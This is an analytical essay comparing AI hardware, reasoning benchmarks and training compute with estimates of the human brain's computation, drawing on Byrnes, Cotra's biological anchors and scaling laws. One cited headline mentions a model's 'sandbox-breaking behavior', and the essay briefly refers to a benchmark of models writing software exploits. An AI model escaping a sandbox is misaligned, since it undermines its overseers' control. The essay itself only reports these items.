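The table compares Byrnes's RTX 4090 gaming card with an eight-chip server and two data-centre racks. The server column is based on eight chips of the kind in a GB200 rack.

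| | RTX 4090 | Eight-chip server | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Memory | 24 GB | 1.5 TB | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| 8-bit copies of Mistral Large 4 that fit | 0 | 1 | 12 | 19 |

The table lists the data-centre speeds for 4-bit arithmetic and the gaming card's speed for 32-bit, so it exaggerates the difference. The RTX 4090 also dates from 2022. SemiAnalysis has already added the Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia's successor to the GB300, to its benchmark.

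The gaming card is fast enough to run Mistral Large 4 but has far too little memory. Generating 50 tokens a second would take about 6% of its advertised arithmetic speed, but the 8-bit weights would fill the memory of 44 such cards, and even the 1-bit version would fill ten. Spider's Web puts a gaming computer's main memory at 16 to 32 gigabytes, so most of the 1-bit version would have to stay on disk. At about 7 gigabytes a second, which is fast for a disk, reading the experts chosen for each token would take around a second, and generating a million tokens would take more than a week.

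In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 100 gigabytes of memory (his corrected figure) would be enough for a human-level AI. Mistral Large 4 needs a twentieth of that compute and ten times the memory. His estimate might still be right for a program nobody has written, but present models need a different kind of machine from the one he had in mind.

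An eight-chip server holds the 8-bit model with some memory left for users' contexts, and News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that every example in the model's documentation uses eight chips. A rack is mainly useful for serving more people. For a model this large, NVIDIA recommends software that spreads the experts over many chips and balances the work between them. Spreading the work this way relies on the rack's fast internal connections.

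The extra chips do little to speed up a single answer. If Epoch AI's corrections for real machines also apply to Mistral Large 4, the server could give a single user about 130 tokens a second and the GB200 rack about 190. The rack has nine times the server's bandwidth, but both have a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which accounts for nearly all the time the rack takes.

### Reasoning at length

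A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or an olympiad problem. If it had to answer in the next token, it could use only about 10¹¹ FLOP. A reasoning model does more arithmetic before it answers by writing out its working, called a chain of thought. To multiply 37 by 48, it can write that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 8 is 296, and then add the two. Each intermediate result becomes part of the context, where later passes through the model can use it. Training that rewards correct final answers encourages the model to check its steps and abandon approaches that aren't working.

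Users can change how much reasoning a model writes out. Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes, and Mistral recommends the high mode for the hardest problems. The company's comparison of coding agents, which read files, run programs and correct their own mistakes, reports average use in millions of tokens per task. Much of that is probably material the agents read rather than their own reasoning. A million tokens would be a generous but not unreasonable allowance for one self-contained problem.

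A million tokens at 10¹¹ FLOP each take 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in 100 seconds. It would take one second at the high end of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and nearly three hours at the low end, 10¹³ FLOP/s. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output.

Putnam contestants have half an hour for each of the twelve problems. In that time, a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 18 times as much as the model does in a million tokens. But the model needs five and a half hours to write a million tokens at 50 tokens a second, and almost an hour and a half even at the rack's 190. If the model has to match an expert's performance in roughly the same time, it could run out of time despite using far less arithmetic than the expert.

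The comparison also overstates how much computation the brain uses for mathematics, because the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s includes sight and balance. And a count of operations doesn't measure whether the answer is correct.

The calculation for the model leaves out attention, which takes more arithmetic as the chain grows. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's formula implies that attention takes about as many FLOP as the weights once the context reaches roughly 8,000 tokens. Over an unbroken chain of a million tokens, the average context is half a million. If Mistral Large 4 has similar attention, the chain would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 40 times the simple estimate. The brain would then need more than an hour to match the model's arithmetic, instead of 100 seconds, and the model would have used twice as much arithmetic as the Putnam contestant.

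Splitting the million tokens into a hundred separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each avoids most of this extra computation, because no context grows long. Attention then adds less than 50% to the simple estimate. The attempts can run as a batch, so at 50 tokens a second each, all finish in 200 seconds. Splitting works well if a program can pick out a correct answer, but much less well for a proof that somebody has to read, and it doesn't help with a problem that can't be solved in 10,000 tokens.

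## How well present models reason on short, well-defined problems

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems whose answers a person or a program can mark, to measure how often a model is correct. All the models below run on chips that companies have already installed, so an expert-level score on problems new to the model is direct evidence that existing hardware can run human-level reasoning on narrow tasks.

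### Mathematics

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI reported a perfect score for its GPT-5.2 on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*).

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is much harder. Its problems are original and mostly unpublished, and the hardest, Tier 4, come from research mathematics. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by June 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Anthropic's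 Claude Fable 5 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model.

The last three scores come from a corrected version of the test, which fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the rise may be due to the correction, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. The correction can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because both were tested on the corrected version.

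Epoch AI describes the problems that AI was solving by the end of 2025 as "designed to be solvable only by top human experts". This standard reflects the problems' intended difficulty rather than measured human performance. A specialist might do well on the few problems in her own field and badly on the rest, so a model that solves nearly all of them probably has more breadth than any single mathematician.

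### Puzzles and general knowledge

The ARC-AGI puzzles test reasoning that needs no specialist knowledge. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private problems of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. It also reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and that at least two of them solved it.

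OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on the first version, level with the two human testers, and at 95.0% on the second. The second score is harder to interpret because a puzzle counts as solvable by humans if two people out of ten can solve it, so an ordinary person working alone might solve far fewer than all of them.

| Benchmark | OpenAI model in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
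| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.6% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The last two columns come from OpenAI's September 2026 table, in which the models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. All six models in that table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, so it no longer distinguishes them well.

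Humanity's Last Exam is the exception to the near-perfect scores. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), more than 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions on over 100 subjects. The best model scored 8.3% when the test appeared in January 2025 and 48.4% in February 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Some of the questions test memory more than reasoning. One asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, which can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Another describes a block sliding on a rail with a rod attached and asks how the forces are related, which does require reasoning in the sense used here. The overall score doesn't separate the two, but two results suggest that weak recall accounts for part of the shortfall. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by ten points on Tier 4 but trails it by eight on this exam.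 Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the leading model scored only 54 on a separate test of factual recall, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The organisers' method of choosing questions also lowers scores. They gave each submission to several models and removed every question that any of them answered correctly, which left about 13,000 of more than 70,000. A question with a wrong answer key would tend to survive this filter, because a model's correct answer would be marked as a mistake. Specialists then vetted the remaining questions and presumably caught many such errors, but a solver who answers every question correctly may still not get a perfect score.

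### Reasons to distrust the scores

A model's training text may have included a benchmark's problems, or close copies of them. The clearest sign that this affects scores comes from OpenAI's tests on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the flaws, so the company built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, but drops this large make any score on old, public problems hard to trust.

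This suspicion applies more directly to FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 secret. If OpenAI had trained its models on the 28, they should do better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of them and 55% of the secret ones. With so few problems the difference could be chance, and on the easier tiers the model did better on the problems OpenAI has, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which at least 15 are still secret unless OpenAI's access has grown. GPT-6 Astra can have missed only about one of the 43, which is harder to explain by training on the problems OpenAI has.

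Keeping test problems secret doesn't prevent models from training on similar ones, and they have certainly trained on many. But a human expert also solves a hard integral partly because she has done hundreds of others, and nobody concludes that she isn't reasoning. The objection is stronger against the claim that a model could handle a kind of problem it hadn't been prepared for. The claim that existing hardware is enough for human-level reasoning on narrow tasks doesn't require that ability.

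Faulty questions can also distort scores. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software, and Buntz's table lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. Rejecting correct solutions lowers scores, while training on the problems raises them, so GPT-5.2's score could be too low or too high.

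Scores can also depend on who runs the test and how. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, from runs in its own research environment, and its comparisons with competitors are not always like for like. In November 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and announced a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. The two models had used different effort settings, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that one score covered 122 tasks and the other 113. The software around a model can matter even more. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Fable 5.2's score on a set of interactive puzzles as 79% with one version of that software and 97.7% with another.

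Small disagreements about scores can decide which model holds a record. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a computer, with a gain of nine points over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch table had GPT-6 Astra at 64.6%, which would put the new model at about 73.6%, just below the 74.6% that thezvi's list gives Fable 5.2. The same list has GPT-6 Astra at 68%, which would put the new model at about 77% and make the claim correct.

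None of this explains a rise in score from 13% to 97.6%. Epoch AI ran the tests of GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5 itself. Its score of 88% for Fable 5 agrees with the 87.8% in OpenAI's table, although OpenAI may have copied Epoch's number. Testing models on problems that have no known answer, and having a program check the proofs, gives stronger evidence.

### Problems nobody had solved

Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, 652 of them were still unsolved. Many of the problems that AI had already solved were ones few people had ever tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) systematically tests models on difficult Erdős problems. Bloom picked 68 that he considered both hard and important, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

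Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on 68 math problems. A model must submit each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet connection, but it can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. No solution to any of the problems existed in August, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one.

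Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two and ran out of budget on the other 66. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different arrangements of the software. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
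|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Based on the prices in the table, the successful ones cost less than $5,400. Nearly all the rest was spent on 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, and all 172 failed. The three additional solutions each cost more than the $300 limit, but two of them cost at most slightly more than $400. Astra mostly either solved a problem fairly cheaply or did not solve it at all, even though a typical failed attempt cost about $1,200.

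These failures don't show that the hardware was too weak. By 29 October somebody had solved 17 of the 68, and many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The company's chips had not changed much since August, so the improvement came from a better model, more computation per problem, or both. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their mathematical results.

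Requiring a Lean proof also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. In such a case, a model might find the key idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof. Large teams of agents can now do this work much faster. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. But the 30-hour run used 30,000 hours of agent work, far more than a $300 budget would cover.

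Experts' score on the 68 problems in August was zero, and this is the fairest human score to use for the running claim. The test therefore demands more than expert-level performance, so a model that fails most of it may still reason as well as most professionals.

For more than a decade, mathematicians knew only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of them as a calculation that physicists began in 2003 and found too laborious to finish. The model completed it largely on its own. That is impressive, though it may owe more to the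 model's ability to carry out long calculations than to insight.

### How little hardware is enough

The companies don't say which machines produced these scores, but prices give a rough upper limit on how much hardware was used. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $2,174, or roughly a dollar a question, to run Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 53.3%. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, a dollar buys at most 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce that many in under seven minutes.

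The cost of a given result is also falling. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost, two and a half months after the older model's launch. The newer model must have used fewer tokens, because price cuts alone would not have reduced the cost that much. The largest cut was 60%, for input text that the system has already stored, so the same number of tokens would have cost at least 40% as much. Unless the newer model does more arithmetic per token, it needs less hardware for a better score.

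The hardware needs of open-weight models are more certain, because anyone can see what they run on. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trail the best closed models by about four months. If that lag also holds for hard mathematics, then by the autumn of 2026 open models should match the scores of 75% to 88% that GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had on Tier 4 in June. A model with a trillion weights, such as Mistral Large 4, fits on a server with eight chips, so a server of that size may be enough to solve most of Tier 4. However, the four-month lag is for general ability, and open models can trail by more on the hardest problems.

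Much cheaper models still score considerably lower. In a Tom's Hardware comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that costs about a thirteenth as much per task, scores 32.

A program built for a single kind of problem can need less computation. ARC Prize holds an annual contest for the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computation. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize gave the first paper award to A. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*. General models matched these systems on price soon afterwards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both of the first two ARC-AGI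 tests at a negligible cost per puzzle.

When a model solves a problem, the hardware it ran on was powerful enough for that problem. If it fails, a better program might still succeed on the same hardware, as the rise in Tier 4 scores suggests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the early successes on open problems an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. Those successes also prove that the chips were sufficient for the problems solved, though they don't establish how often a model will succeed.

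Modest hardware can be enough to solve an open mathematical problem. GPT-6 Astra found the first solution to Erdős problem 74, which had been open for at least thirty years, in 15 hours and for $218. At $50 per million tokens, that paid for at most 4.4 million tokens of output, or about 80 a second. The model's size is secret, but if it does ten times as much arithmetic per token as Mistral Large 4, writing the output would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that in an hour and a quarter. If attention over long contexts multiplied the arithmetic by 40, as it might for an unbroken chain of a million tokens, the total would equal about two days of the brain's arithmetic.

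## How much computation training takes, compared with a human lifetime

OpenAI had to train GPT-6 Astra before it could solve any Erdős problem. The human counterpart of that training is the upbringing and years of learning a mathematician needs before she can do research.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times as much. The ratio depends entirely on the estimate for the brain:

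| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP by age thirty | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 |

Training Grok 4 took as much computation as a human lifetime if the brain performs 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's main range. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the high end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, a brain would perform that much computation in about six days.

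If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training runs only recently exceeded the computation of a human lifetime. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, a tenth of a lifetime, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest runs would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to confirm this.

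If a human lifetime's arithmetic amounts to 10²⁴ FLOP, existing hardware can do it quickly. A single GB200 rack would take about a month at full speed, and perhaps three months in practice. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and could do it in eleven minutes. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 would need less than a day to match a lifetime's arithmetic, and if the brain runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would need about 21 years.

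Training Grok 4 took more computation than a person needs to learn, partly because the model learned more subjects. A large model learns law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of languages, and no thirty-year-old knows all of that. Raising 500 specialists would take as much computation as training Grok 4, though they would use most of it to learn the same things, such as how to see, walk and talk.

### Words and tokens

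The difference in data is larger. Researchers who study language learning commonly estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. An adult who read or listened during every waking moment for thirty years, at three or four words a second, would take in about 2.2 billion words, or 3 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 5,000 times this upper limit for an adult and more than 100,000 times the child's total.

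The small number of words people learn from is a better guide to how efficiently they learn to reason than the total data from their senses. At one megabyte a second, the low end of Moravec's range for the eyes and ears, thirty years of waking life comes to about 600 terabytes, more than the 60 or 70 terabytes of Llama's training text. But most of the sensory data is nearly worthless for learning, because each moment's view closely resembles the last, and people born blind learn to reason perfectly well without any visual data.

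### How to divide a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can spend it on a larger model or on more text, and doubling the number of weights halves the number of tokens the budget allows. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find the best split. One of their methods was to fit a formula for the loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

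*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with infinitely many weights and infinite text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it penalties of about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, so it was much too large for the amount of text. Hoffmann's team spent roughly the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did beat the larger model on most tests. This work led to a rule of thumb of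 about 20 tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times the weights and ten times the text.

Developers soon stopped following the rule, because it minimises only training compute. A company that expects to produce trillions of tokens for customers saves money with a smaller model, even if that model takes more compute to train to the same standard. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 were also smaller than the compute-optimal size, and that notably larger models returned only in late 2025. The formula also leaves out the later rounds of training that reward correct answers, which now use a substantial share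 of the compute for some models.

The amount of compute and training text doesn't fully determine how well a model performs, either. Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

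### Years of training per year of work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares the computation needed for training with the computation needed for use. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as that engineer's next year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and mostly wants to "shrug".

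Karnofsky's ratio of 300 million is so large partly because it describes a hypothetical future system that takes a very large amount of computation to train. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a year's work takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the ratio implies a training run of about 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times Grok 4's. For a model of the kind that exists now, with 100 billion active weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens and producing 50 tokens a second, the ratio is about 19,000.

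That is still a thousand times the human ratio, and the gap needs explaining even if every estimate in the table of brain speeds is wrong. A person's ratio is 20 whatever the brain's FLOP/s, because she uses the same brain at about the same speed to learn for twenty years and to work for one. For a language model, the number of weights cancels out, because training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token and use takes 2. The ratio is therefore three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens the model produces in a year. So the model has to process more than 6,000 times as many tokens in training as it produces in a year.

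If Byrnes is right about the brain, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP at his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. He concludes that if a gaming computer can run a human-level AI, people could also train one from scratch on widely available hardware, given an algorithm that learns as a person does.

### Large brains with little to read

One explanation, which Byrnes reports from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that people are undertrained for the size of their brains. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as one weight, the rule of 20 tokens per weight calls for 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about 14 million years of non-stop reading. Early humans died of other causes long before they could learn from that much data, but evolution could give them large brains, and a larger network generally learns more from the same amount of data.

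Byrnes sees "a kernel of truth" in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is much smaller than the argument requires. He also finds the argument hard to reconcile with the way people's skills level off. Finally, he sees little reason to expect a law fitted to transformers, the design behind current language models, to hold for the cortex.

His point about memory is weaker than it looks, because even with his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, at one byte per weight, the rule still implies about 14,000 years of reading. A correction he added in 2024 also weakens it. He had confused the useful information a brain stores with its capacity to store information, and he now thinks a learner benefits from having much more capacity than it ends up using, because it can keep track of countless unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one builds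 up. If so, the number of synapses may be the right measure of size after all.

The formula poses a bigger problem for Shulman's explanation. If a model of unlimited size were trained on 3 billion tokens, the upper estimate for thirty years of human language, the size penalty would vanish, but the data penalty would be 0.91, so the loss couldn't fall below 2.60. An ordinary model with about 600 million weights and 26 billion training tokens would reach the same loss, and such a model is far less capable than an educated adult. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, and loss is a poor measure of human ability, since people reason well despite being bad at predicting the next token. Still, if brains learned as transformers do, size alone would not make up for so little text.

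### What evolution paid for

A baby doesn't start from random weights. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the brain it is born with, so perhaps the lifetime calculation leaves out most of the training. Ajeya Cotra made this one of six hypotheses, or anchors, in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wanted to know how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI summarised her estimates in 2022:

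| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The neural-network anchors assume a model that does as much arithmetic as a brain, and estimate how much data it would need with rules of the kind Hoffmann's team later refined. They differ in the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. That might be one sentence for a true-or-false question but years for running a company, in which case each of the many examples the model needs would take correspondingly more computation. The genome anchor uses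 the longest horizons but assumes a model with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra's lifetime figure is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above. Before her final adjustment it was about 10²⁷, and much of the difference probably comes from a penalty she applied because human technology tends to be less efficient than nature's. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that she set this penalty at a factor of about 300 by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the V100 chip with the brain. Most of those comparisons have nothing to do with learning algorithms, and would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

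She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be transformative. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II, was clearly not transformative.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the computation of an average animal, which she took to be about that of a nematode worm, by the roughly 10²¹ animals alive at any time, and summed this over the time since the first neurons. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check her result by converting the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. Using the efficiency of the human brain or body, they got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These bounds are hard to reproduce, and the draft does little to support Cotra's estimate. The sunlight that has reached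 the Earth in 600 million years comes to about 3 × 10³³ joules, which would be enough for more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency, so the bounds must rest on further assumptions about how little of that energy was available for thinking.

Even if we knew how much computation evolution used, we wouldn't know how much of it an AI developer has to repeat. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so a baby can't inherit much knowledge the way a copied model does. It inherits a design for a brain that learns well, which evolution found by blind trial and error. Engineers may find an equivalent with much less computation. Byrnes expects that a small team could work out the necessary settings and network structure with some trial and error. Nobody has done so yet, so the design may be more intricate than he thinks.

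### How the anchors have fared

Cotra's forecast gave a median date of about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that she correctly predicted AI would improve through ever larger training runs, and that most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. When the forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

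These measured rates allow a rough test of the anchors. If training has become three times as efficient each year through better algorithms, as Alexander says, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. As Cotra suspected, the anchor was probably too low for transformative AI built with methods like those of 2020, although she put a wide range around the median.

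Narrow reasoning turned out to need much less computation than the other anchors. By 2026 models were solving research-level mathematics problems after training runs that probably used far less than the short-horizon anchor's 10³² FLOP, and so less than a billionth of evolution's 10⁴¹. Developers could therefore get expert-level reasoning of this kind without rerunning anything like natural selection. The anchors may still hold for a transformative model, which would have to do much more than solve bounded problems.

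### A shortage of hardware or of sample efficiency

Developers have used existing chips to train models that solve FrontierMath problems, so the claim that current hardware is enough to train models for narrow reasoning no longer depends on comparisons with the brain. These models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they improve little for each unit of data, so developers trained them on enormous quantities of text and practice problems. This approach suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check millions of attempted answers. It works much less well for skills that leave few written examples and take months to show results.

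More computing can replace some of the missing data. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, challenges researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. Its first winners scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words, partly because they went over the same text many times. Those tests are far easier than research mathematics, but the result suggests that the gap in data between children and models can be narrowed.

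Brains also seem to use a lot of computation per word. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by 3 billion tokens gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, over 100 times what Meta used per token to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If this is why people can learn from so few words, sample efficiency depends partly on hardware. But a developer who matched that computation per token, and trained a model on only a lifetime's worth of words, would need just 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run, a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. Many companies could afford that today, but none has a method for using it to train a model to the level of an educated adult.

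Unless the brain performs far more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the remaining gap is in how much AI systems learn from each example. Forecasting models can easily leave this out. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, follows Cotra in treating compute as the main driver of progress and, according to its documentation, does not account for the availability and quality of data. With present methods, companies still gain from larger training runs, so chips can limit what they achieve even though a more efficient learner would need far fewer.

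## How far better algorithms can replace more hardware

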